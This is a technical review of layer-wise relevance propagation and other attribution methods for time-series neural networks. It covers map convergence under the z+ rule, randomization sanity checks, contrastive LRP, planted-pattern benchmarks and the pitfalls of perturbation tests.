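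Suppressors are useful to temporal networks because an earlier reading often serves as a baseline for a later one. When a sensor drifts, a filter can remove the drift by subtracting the earlier value. In an electrocardiogram, for example, the voltage before the large spike may carry no information about a heart attack by itself. A high relevance score there can mean that the network used the voltage for comparison, not that anything happened at that moment.

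Whether this counts as an error depends on what the map is for. Samek and colleagues say that an explanation must identify the features the model uses. By that standard, LRP-0 correctly scores the second sensor, because setting it to zero would raise the output from 2 to 5 in the first row of the table. This is also the appropriate standard for tracing what drives a hidden unit, because the unit's activation depends on the suppressor.

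A relevance map can mislead when someone reads it as a statement about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without affecting the real outcome, so a treatment aimed at it would be useless. An expert may also reject a sound model because it relies on a measurement with no known connection to the disease. Samek and colleagues suggest that explanations could help discover unknown causal relationships, for instance between genes and survival. A gene with high relevance may be worth investigating, but it need not even be correlated with survival.

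To find out whether a highlighted reading is informative, a researcher needs the outcome data as well as the network. The researcher can test whether the reading is associated with the outcome by itself, and then whether it adds information about the outcome once the other readings are known. A suppressor passes only the second test. *Scrutinizing XAI* also recommends running the explanation method on simulated data that resembles the real application and in which the informative inputs are known in advance.

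## Does the map depend on which unit is explained?

A relevance map is informative about a unit only if a different unit would get a different map. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) tested this in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, using a photograph of toys and eight active units from the image network VGG-16. The units were in the first fully connected layer, where every unit receives input from the whole image. With the z+ rule in the hidden layers, LRP produced almost the same map for all eight.

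The units differed in ways that the ordinary maps did not show. A modified version of LRP, described below, highlighted a lion for one unit, a gorilla for another and a panda for a third. When Gu and colleagues replaced the small patch that this version ranked highest for a unit, that unit's activation often fell more than any other's.

### Why the maps converge

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the problem to the z+ rule. Under this rule, a unit's shares are never negative and add up to 1. The shares for a layer form a matrix with one column per upper unit, and passing relevance through several layers multiplies the matrices together. Suppose that every layer has two units and the same shares:

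$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below it and 30% to the second. Two layers down, the first input receives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.61 of the first unit's relevance. The table's last column shows the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 when they have the same shape.

| Layers | Map of the first unit | Map of the second unit | Cosine similarity |
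|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.999 |

Each layer shrinks the gap between the maps to 30% of its previous size. After ten layers the gap is about 0.000006, and both maps are very close to (4/7, 3/7). The product is then close to a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column, so the starting unit affects only the scale of the map.

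This happens because every new column is a weighted average of the old ones, so the columns can only move closer together. With negative shares, they can move apart. For example, with columns of (1.5, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), the gap grows from 1.3 after one layer to 1.69 after two and 2.2 after three.

Sixt and colleagues proved convergence for any sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only when their units share no inputs. The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but the convergence can be fast. In a simulation with non-negative matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, the columns of their product became indistinguishable at the computer's numerical precision after seven multiplications.

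### Which methods escaped?

Sixt and colleagues then used 200 images to test trained versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers.

In one test, maps for a random class were compared with maps for the correct class using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. On one photograph, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable.

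Another test is more relevant to hidden units. Sixt and colleagues left the network unchanged, replaced the relevance in an upper layer with different sets of random numbers, and passed each set down to the input. The cosine similarity between the resulting maps reached at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. For α1β0 on the small network, the median was above 0.999999, so six layers were enough to make the maps nearly identical up to scale.

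LRP-0 did not converge because it is equivalent to gradient × input, whose matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets negative weights convert one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this conversion, DeepLIFT converged too.

Having some negative shares does not always prevent convergence. LRP-α2β1 has them and still converged. LRP-α5β4 converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. LRP-γ was not tested, but it approaches the z+ rule as γ grows, so it should also converge when γ is large.

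The composite schemes recommended for image networks helped only partly. With LRP-0 in VGG-16's dense layers, the starting point could change how strongly each region of the image was highlighted, but not the details within a region. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged across the whole image. A map that starts at a convolutional unit would not get even the partial benefit seen in VGG-16, because it does not pass through the dense layers.

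Gu and colleagues had argued instead that the pattern of active ReLUs and max pooling winners determines the map, and that this pattern is the same for every starting unit. But LRP-0 sends relevance through the same active units and winners, and its maps did change with the starting unit. The pattern can therefore explain what the maps have in common, but not why they are nearly identical under z+.

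### What follows for a temporal network?

None of these experiments used hidden units in a time-series network, so the consequences for one have to be worked out from the mechanism.

The number of layers below the unit matters most. For a first-layer unit, the method divides relevance only once, so there is no product of matrices to converge. The input rule can still erase the difference between channels. The flat rule, for example, ignores the weights, so every first-layer channel at the same position gets the same map, apart from scale. The w² rule at least preserves differences in the sizes of the filters' weights.

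Even in the second layer, the map may depend little on which unit is explained. For two dense layers with 256 units between them, random normal weights and equally active inputs, the expected cosine similarity between the z+ maps of two upper units is about 0.32 after one layer and 0.98 after two. Each upper unit's map averages over so many lower units that their individual differences mostly cancel. Trained filters are more selective than random ones, so maps may converge more slowly in a real network, but having few layers does little to prevent convergence when the layers are wide.

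Separation in time better protects maps from converging. Under the strides assumed earlier for Cho and colleagues' gesture network, second-layer units at least 13 positions apart share no input time steps, so their maps cannot converge. The risk of convergence is greatest for units at the same position in different channels, especially in deep layers, because they share their entire receptive field. If these maps converged, they would correctly show which part of the input each unit responded to, but not what distinguished one channel from another.

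In *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022) started a contrastive form of LRP from each frame's score for the correct action. In a network with 16 input frames, 97.5% of a frame's relevance fell within an average of 6.6 consecutive frames on one dataset and 8.2 on another, mostly close to the frame itself. The map therefore clearly depended on the starting time, but they explained the same action at every frame, so their results do not show whether two channels at the same moment would get different maps.

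Residual connections should slow convergence because they pass part of a unit's relevance back to the same channel and time step. If half the relevance in the two-unit example passed through them, the gap after three layers would be 0.27 instead of 0.027. The ResNet-50 results show that residual connections do not prevent convergence.

The hospital network of Lauritsen and colleagues combines several of the risks. It has six convolutional layers, and its maps use the z+ and w² rules, which both give non-negative shares. The scores for the illness and for its absence also use the same 64 channel averages. Their maps could therefore have nearly the same shape, even though one score is evidence for the illness and the other is evidence against it. Computing both maps for a few patients would show whether they do.

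### The dispute over randomized weights

A related check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, layer by layer from the output down. Gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, hardly did. When Sixt and colleagues ran the check on VGG-16, the converging LRP rules also gave similar maps after some convolutional layers had been randomized.

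With gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of absolute scores stayed similar. The ranking of signed scores, however, lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately. An image multiplied by random numbers still resembles the image, and the same should be true of a recording. Time-series researchers should therefore keep the signs when they compare LRP-0 maps.

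*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to using the randomization check to rank methods. Several of LRP's original developers co-wrote the paper. It shows that pure noise gets an excellent score because two noisy maps have almost no similarity by SSIM, and that noisy gradients benefit in the same way. In tests that covered the highest-ranked parts of an image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient methods, reversing the order from the randomization check.

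They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when upper layers are randomized. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a region, no upper layer can make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. For example, two equally large groups of activations might feed a unit with random weights, with one group ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In a residual network, the skip connections also carry much of the original signal past a randomized layer.

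These are good reasons not to expect a completely new map, but they don't explain why an intact network would give nearly the same map for a cat and a dog, or for two random sets of starting relevance. Binder, Weber and colleagues accept that randomization should change an explanation, but recommend the check only as a yes-or-no test of whether it does.

The result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images, as did the ordinary gradient. This suggests some failures arise when an image contains only one thing worth highlighting. Recordings with a single prominent spike could cause the same problem.

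*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapts the check to time series by randomizing one more layer at a time and averaging the SSIM between the original map and each resulting map. Like the original check, this score favors noisy maps. For a hidden unit, the randomization should start with the unit's own incoming weights and continue toward the input, because the layers above the unit don't affect its map.

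### Subtracting what the maps share

The method that separated the eight units in the toy photograph is contrastive LRP. It computes a second map for an opposite concept, subtracts it from the first and sets negative results to zero:

$$R_{\text{contrast}}=\max(0,\;R-R_{\text{dual}})$$

The opposite of a class can be all the other classes. For a hidden unit, Gu and colleagues reverse the signs of its incoming weights and run LRP again with the same starting relevance. Under the z+ rule, the original map shows the inputs that raised the unit's activation, and the new map shows those that lowered it.

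The subtraction can recover a difference only if some of it remains in the maps. Suppose one lower unit excites the explained unit, another inhibits it, and their maps are the two in the last row of the earlier table. The difference is 0.027 at the first input and −0.027 at the second, so the contrastive map assigns everything to the first input, even though the maps differ by only 2.7% of the relevance. For this reason, Sixt and colleagues object that contrastive LRP does not remove the underlying convergence.

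Gu and colleagues also measured how far a class score fell when they replaced the patch around the highest-scoring pixel.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP did better than ordinary LRP on both networks, though only slightly on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation caused the largest drop on VGG-16, even though its maps barely depend on the upper layers. A map that finds important pixels is therefore not necessarily specific to the score being explained.

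The subtraction in contrastive LRP can also cancel the relevance of an input that drove the unit, because the method shows only what favored the unit over its opposite. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the correct input's relevance, so a wrong input is credited instead. In a time series, a spike might feed both the inputs that raise a unit and those that lower it. The spike could then vanish from the contrastive map even though removing it would change the activation.

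### Do the maps mostly redraw the input?

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers another explanation for the similar maps. A ReLU unit without a bias is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input. The sum of many active units' weights, with only positive coefficients, therefore resembles the input. Random weights produce this resemblance as well as trained ones if they point evenly in all directions. An ordinary gradient also includes negative coefficients, which spoil the resemblance.

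This covers guided backpropagation, unlike the argument about non-negative matrices. When Zheng and colleagues used such rules in more layers of VGG-16, the map became more like the input, as they had predicted. However, their analysis leaves out the denominators of the z+ rule, which differ from unit to unit.

They also tried to show that their explanation is better than the two earlier ones. To test Sixt and colleagues' explanation, they deleted most of the weights in upper layers instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in a dense layer. The maps lost much of their content, whereas changes in the layers above should not affect a converged map. But with so few connections left, many units may have no inputs in common, which is one of the exceptions in the theorem, so the result is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems.

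Zheng and colleagues computed maps starting from either the strongest or the weakest 10% of the active units in a layer. In the higher layers, both gave the same map, so strong activations cannot be the main cause. Convergence to rank one also predicts this result. The two explanations are compatible, since the maps could converge to a single pattern that resembles the input. In a temporal network, a map that closely follows the recording may therefore contain little information about the unit.

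### Stable averages are not specific maps

Averaging maps over slightly altered copies of an input reduces noise, but it cannot separate two channels whose maps are already similar. The 2025 analysis of LRP bounds by Binder and colleagues shows that the error in such averages shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, as it does for gradients. Under LRP-αβ, however, the scores have a limit that does not depend on the weights, and this also limits the error.

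If the starting relevance is 1, 185 copies are enough to bring an α1β0 score within 0.1 of its long-run average with 95% confidence. The same guarantee for α2β1 in a two-layer network requires 144 times as many copies.

In experiments on three image networks, the difference between two separate averages of gradient maps was hundreds to tens of thousands of times larger than the difference between two averages of α1β0 maps, mostly because the gradients had a larger scale. After rescaling, the ratio was about 2 to 5, and α2β1 had little or no advantage on ResNet-50.

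Binder and colleagues suggest that LRP scores change so little when weights are randomized because they don't depend on the size of the weights. This can explain why the scores stay small, but not why they fall in the same places. A method that returned the same map for every unit would also show no change when weights are randomized.

### Comparing channels at one position

Anyone with a trained network can check for this problem by choosing a position where several channels of the same layer are active, computing a map for each channel with the LRP rules they intend to use, and comparing every pair of maps. The maps all cover the same receptive field, so any differences must come from the channels.

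Cosine similarity can make unrelated maps look alike when all their scores are positive. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, two unrelated maps have a similarity of about 0.5. Subtracting each map's mean within the receptive field before comparing them lowers this to about zero. The comparison should exclude time steps outside the field, because both maps are zero there and this would raise the similarity again. Repeating the comparison layer by layer shows where the channels become hard to tell apart.

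Similar maps can be correct, since two channels may have learned the same pattern, and maps may differ only because they are noisy. We can separate these cases by computing LRP-0 maps for the same units, deleting the few time steps that score highest for each channel, and recording how far every channel's activation falls.

| z+ maps | LRP-0 maps | Effect of the deletions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
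| Alike | Different | Each channel falls most when its own steps go | The z+ rule hides a real difference |
| Alike | Alike | All channels fall together | The channels respond to the same pattern |
| Alike | Different | No channel depends more on its own steps | The LRP-0 maps differ mainly through noise |
| Different | Different | Each channel falls most when its own steps go | The maps are specific to their channels |

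## Do the maps find the right time steps when the answer is known?

The most direct check on a relevance map is to plant a pattern at a known place in artificial recordings, train a model to detect it, and see whether the map marks that place. Ling and colleagues did this for ROCKET-LRP, their method for passing relevance back through ROCKET's random filters.

### Planted patterns

Ling and colleagues' main test uses series of 50 or 200 time steps from one sensor. About 60% of the series contain one cycle of a sine wave, ten steps long, at a random position, and the model classifies each series by whether the wave is present. The outputs of 5,000 random filters go to either logistic regression or XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Both classifiers were at least 95% accurate. For each correctly classified series with a wave, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring time steps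 lay inside the wave.

The experiment compared ROCKET-LRP with three methods that treat the model as a black box. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing inputs in many combinations, permutation shuffles values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. The bottom row shows the overlap expected from choosing ten steps at random.

| Method | XGBoost, 50 steps | XGBoost, 200 steps | Logistic, 50 steps | Logistic, 200 steps |
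|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET-LRP | 8.65 | 8.25 | 8.39 | 8.21 |
| ROCKET-LRP started from LinearSHAP | – | – | 7.53 | 6.84 |
| KernelSHAP | 6.38 | 6.15 | 6.38 | 6.22 |
| Permutation | 6.14 | 6.20 | 6.14 | 6.31 |
| LIME | 1.88 | 0.41 | 1.88 | 0.50 |
| Random choice | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

ROCKET-LRP found most of the wave even in the longer series, while LIME did no better than chance. Some of the figures for 50 steps look wrong. The mean reported for ROCKET-LRP with XGBoost is 8.65, but the reported percentiles allow a mean of at most about 8.5, and the three rival methods have identical means for two different classifiers. The results for 200 steps show a similar gap without these problems.

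The shape of the wave may explain why the best scores are close to 8. A full cycle sampled at ten points starts and ends at zero, so two of the ten "correct" steps add only slight noise. The other eight range in size from 0.17 to 0.49, well above the noise's standard deviation of 0.05. A rule that multiplies by the input value should pick out those eight and mostly miss the two ends. Ling and colleagues do not describe the rest of the series. If it is close to zero, picking the ten largest readings would also score about 8, so the test should include that baseline too.

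The two ROCKET-LRP rows for logistic regression use the same filters and backward pass but different starting relevance. One starts from the classifier's coefficients and the other from LinearSHAP, which compares each filter's output with its average. Starting from LinearSHAP lowered the overlap by 1.4 steps in the longer series, and the maps missed the wave completely in five of them. A poor map can therefore come from the starting relevance rather than the propagation rule.

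In another dataset, each sample has three sequences, and the model has to detect whether the first contains any spikes while ignoring spikes in the other two. An explanation counts as correct if its highest score falls within one step of a real spike.

| Method | XGBoost, 30 steps | XGBoost, 60 steps | Logistic, 30 steps | Logistic, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET-LRP | 98.1% | 94.8% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
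| KernelSHAP | 65.1% | 38.7% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| Permutation | 83.7% | 86.5% | 90.6% | 80.7% |
| LIME | 6.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 10.6% |

This is a stronger result, because a method that just marked the largest values would often pick out a spike in the wrong sequence. A random guess would be correct about 7% of the time with 30 steps and 4% with 60.

The chance rate matters even more when the scoring is lenient. *Explainable Prediction of Manufacturing Anomalies via Convolutional Models and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Ling, 2024) tested a forerunner of ROCKET-LRP on sine waves of 100 steps with six planted outliers. At least one of the ten highest-scoring steps was within two steps of an outlier in 99.6% of the series, but ten random steps would achieve this about 95% of the time. The highest-scoring step alone is more informative, since it was that close to an outlier in 68.2% of the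 series, against about 27% by chance.

Planted patterns test the model and the map together. The pattern is the only evidence in the series, so an accurate model must use some of it, but not necessarily all. If a model recognizes the wave by its steep middle section, a correct map would mark only a few of the ten steps and get a low score. The Python package *xaitimesynth* (2026) supports tests of this kind but leaves the same ambiguity, because it can supply the location of the evidence but not the part of it that a trained network uses.

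### Deeper networks

ROCKET's filters form a single layer, so its results provide little evidence about networks in which relevance passes through many layers. Ling also applied LRP to InceptionTime, a deep network that runs filters of several lengths side by side, and considered the maps less reliable.

The thesis illustrates the concern with a small example. One hidden unit adds inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 to get 1, another adds 2.001 and −2 to get 0.001, and the output adds the two units to get 1.001. LRP-0 gives the four inputs relevances of 0.5, 0.5, 2.001 and −2, so the scores largest in magnitude go to the inputs of the unit that contributed only 0.001. Ling calls this a contradiction, but whether it is an error depends on the activation function. Deleting the third input would lower the output by 2.001 without a ReLU, but by only 0.001 with a ReLU, because the hidden unit would then output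 0 instead of −2.

To reduce this noise, Ling removed the smallest fifth of the relevance scores at one layer near the output. He then retrained the network on only the 30 highest-scoring of the 1,248 inputs in the factory data. Its accuracy fell from 0.66 with all the inputs to 0.63, while the single-layer model's accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.68 in the same test. Ling took this difference as evidence that LRP works better in shallow models. However, he chose the 30 inputs from maps of the same test recordings he used to measure accuracy, which could have inflated both results.

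In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) used trained neural networks and simulated EEG recordings to compare twelve methods. For signals that differed in timing, they measured the share of relevance that fell on the planted brain response. DeepLIFT did best, followed by LRP and gradient × input. The order was similar for signals that differed in frequency. However, LRP matched the true distribution over the scalp less closely than several methods that produce coarser maps.

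LRP and gradient × input did about equally well at locating the response in time. This is expected if the LRP rule was LRP-0 or LRP-ε with a small ε, since these rules reduce to gradient × input in a ReLU network. The networks were accurate on the timing task, scoring from 99.5% with the weakest noise to 73.7% with the strongest, compared with 25% for guessing. Low accuracy would have made a bad map hard to interpret, because the network might not have found the response either.

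### A system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues avoided planted patterns by using the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations show how each starting value affects the state a short time later. If $\phi(x)$ is one variable of the true later state, the reference score for starting value $i$ is

$$T_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x_i}$$

This is gradient × input computed on the equations instead of the network. They compared it with maps of a network that forecast the system almost perfectly ($R^2=0.9999$), checking whether the two matched in the signs of the scores, the most important variable, the order of the variables and the size of the scores.

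Gradient × input, LRP-ε and LRP-γ agreed well with this reference, $T_i$. Their signs matched in at least 90% of the cases that counted, and the correlation between the sizes of the scores was at least 0.86. LRP-α1β0 did worse, partly because of how Higgs and colleagues built the reference. Any rule that differs from gradient × input will also tend to differ from $T_i$. They therefore call $T_i$ a ground truth only for methods of the matching type, and offer other references for gradients and for methods with an explicit baseline.

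Most of the methods agreed least with their references in regions where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors do not grow in those regions, so a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong dependence on the starting values. Near the crossing between the system's two lobes, small errors grow quickly, so the network has to learn the right dependence, although its forecasts are less accurate. A map that disagrees with the physics may therefore be a correct explanation of a network that has learned the wrong physics.

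Since the network's input has no time axis, this study tests whether LRP identifies the right variable, not the right time step.

### Deleting the highest-scoring steps

Researchers rarely know which time steps matter in real recordings, so most use perturbation tests. They change the inputs that a map marks as important and measure how much the network's output changes or its accuracy drops.

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) published an early comparison on time series, using ten datasets, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*. They changed the time steps whose relevance exceeded a threshold, such as the top 10%, either setting the values to zero or subtracting them from the maximum. In two further tests, they reversed a short stretch starting at each selected step or replaced the stretch with its mean. The table shows the average loss of accuracy for steps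 selected by LRP and for steps selected at random.

| Network | Selection | Zero | Inverted | Reversed stretch | Mean of stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One convolutional layer | Random | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Based on ResNet | LRP | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Based on ResNet | Random | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Recurrent | LRP | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
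| Recurrent | Random | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In most cases, changing the time steps LRP selected clearly did more damage than changing random ones. But when the values were inverted, random changes did more damage in two of the three networks. This may be because inverting scattered values creates many sudden jumps, which can disrupt a network wherever they occur, while the steps LRP selects may lie next to each other and create fewer jumps. The same maps can therefore look good or useless depending on how the values are replaced.

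Two studies of brain signals also found LRP better than chance. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* found similar results for LRP, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Removing less than a tenth of the data, chosen by any of these methods, lowered the predicted class's probability below 0.2. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation mostly did no better than random maps. In the memory recordings of Xiong and colleagues, LRP and gradient × input also nearly tied when the test kept the most relevant sensors instead of removing them.

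### A temporal convolutional network in the strict sense

*Don't Get Me Wrong* includes a causal, dilated network with eight convolutional layers, which makes it the closest of these comparisons to the clinical network of Lauritsen and colleagues. It covers nine explanation methods and six classification datasets. One of its two perturbation tests replaces the highest-scoring values one by one, each with the dataset's mean at that time step. The other replaces a continuous stretch of values around the highest score.

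The two tests gave largely unrelated results. GradCAM, which makes coarse maps from the last convolutional layer, did best when the test replaced single values but poorly when it replaced stretches of values. LRP was about average on the single-value test. No method did well on every measure, and the dataset affected the scores far more than the choice between the two convolutional architectures.

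On the FordB dataset, a random map scored 0.57 for faithfulness in the single-value test with the temporal convolutional network. Because a random map scored this high, *Don't Get Me Wrong* warns that the other methods' scores are not entirely reliable. Training choices also affected the scores, even when the networks were about equally accurate. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, tended to improve the single-value scores, while penalties on large weights tended to improve the scores for stretches.

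LRP failed that check because its maps changed too little when the network's weights were randomized. In the simulated EEG study, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found the opposite. LRP was among the methods that responded most to randomized weights and labels, while plain gradient maps failed. The gradient results may differ because gradient maps often show only absolute values, which look more alike than signed ones. That would not explain why the LRP results differ, since LRP keeps the sign. Until someone finds the cause, researchers have to repeat the check on their own network.

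*Don't Get Me Wrong* used LRP-ε in every layer, with ε set to one billionth. With so small an ε, the rule is practically LRP-0, so the results do not apply to the z+ and w² rules that Lauritsen and colleagues used to make their clinical maps.

A separate test used recordings of a power tool in which people had labeled the start and end of each activity. GradCAM covered the labeled segments best, and LRP scored lower because it marked fewer points. But the labels show when an activity took place, not which moments the network needed to recognize it. If a network identified the use of a screwdriver from its first vibration, a map that marked only that vibration would be correct but score badly. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) has the same problem. It evaluates explanations of electrocardiograms against clinical guidelines, but a network can reach a correct diagnosis without using the sign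 that a cardiologist would use.

### Why perturbation tests can mislead

Replacing a value can create a new pattern. Suppose a filter with weights −1 and 1 detects rises, and a sensor reads 5 at every step, so the filter's output is zero everywhere. Setting one reading to zero creates a fall followed by a rise of 5, and the filter responds strongly next to that step. The change in the network's output reflects this artificial jump, not the importance of the original reading. A mean or an interpolated value is usually less disruptive, but it can still produce a combination of readings that never occurs in practice.

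Higgs and colleagues point out that pressure, wind and temperature constrain each other, so changing one alone can produce a physically impossible state. They suggest changing groups of related variables together. With hospital data, this could mean replacing a patient's pulse and blood pressure for several consecutive hours with values from a similar patient.

Neighboring steps often carry the same information. If a network responds to a high pulse in either of two consecutive hours, deleting one hour changes nothing, although deleting both would. A test that deletes single steps would then mark a correct map as wrong. Deleting whole stretches avoids this problem but favors maps with their scores in one block and can miss evidence that is spread out. *Don't Get Me Wrong* notes that each test favors the methods that fit its assumptions.

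Tests that keep the important inputs can also lead to different conclusions from tests that delete them. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on small photographs, keeping only the pixels with the highest LRP scores lowered the class probability by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.66 for keeping random pixels. But deleting the highest-scoring pixels lowered the probability by 0.64, slightly less than deleting random ones. The highest-scoring pixels were enough for the network to recognize the object, but the deletion test alone would have suggested that the LRP maps were no better than chance.

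The test result can also depend on the class. If a network detects spikes, replacing a spike with the average value changes its answer from "spike" to "no spike", so a good map scores well. In a recording without spikes, replacing any reading with the average leaves the answer unchanged, so every map gets the same poor score. Ling and colleagues evaluated only the recordings that contained a pattern. Two 2025 papers study these class effects, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* and *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Reporting scores separately for each class would at least make the effects visible.

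Some researchers retrain the network on the altered recordings so that its training data includes the replacement values. *TimeSliver* (2026) keeps the highest-ranked steps, sets the others to zero and retrains four kinds of network. It adds steps from highest-ranked to lowest because the useful information in a time series is often spread over many steps. Ling and colleagues did something similar with factory data, using 12 hours of readings from 35 sensors to predict which of four ranges the number of defects would fall into.

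| Inputs kept | ROCKET-LRP | KernelSHAP | Permutation | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

With all the inputs, the accuracy was 0.68, so the half that ROCKET-LRP chose was nearly enough. But retraining measures whether the selected inputs are useful to a new model, not whether the original model used them. The new model can also learn the class from the positions of the zeros alone, for example if the maps always mark the morning before a day with few defects and the evening before a day with many.

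Even a perfect test of single steps would not show how the network combines them. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that one score per input is inadequate for temporal models, including temporal convolutional networks, because what matters is how a value at one time affects values at another. For example, checking only whether two steps have high scores would not show whether the network compared or added them.

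### Testing a hidden unit

All the experiments above test explanations of a model's output. Among the studies of temporal networks discussed here, only Cho and colleagues' perturbation test measured the activations of an internal channel, and its design gave whole receptive fields an advantage over LRP. The output experiments show that LRP can find planted evidence, but not that it can distinguish two channels that respond to different parts of it.

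A perturbation test is in some ways simpler for a hidden unit, because the researcher can measure its activation directly, with no competing classes or softmax. But a ReLU unit's activation cannot fall below zero, so deletions made after it reaches zero provide no further information. Comparisons between methods should therefore focus on the first few deletions.

The random baseline also has to be drawn from inside the receptive field. Under the strides assumed earlier, a second-layer unit in the gesture network covers 102 of 945 time steps. If ten of those 102 steps matter, ten random choices from the whole recording would find about 0.1 of them on average, while ten from the receptive field would find about one. LRP would get this advantage from the network's connections even if its scores within the field were meaningless.

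A researcher could create units with known answers by setting the weights of a few channels by hand inside an otherwise trained network. For example, one second-layer unit could respond to a rise followed 20 steps later by a fall, and another at the same position could respond to the reverse. The researcher would then know which readings drive each unit and could check whether LRP finds them and gives the two units different maps. Planting a pattern in the recordings would not be enough, because a trained unit may respond to something else.
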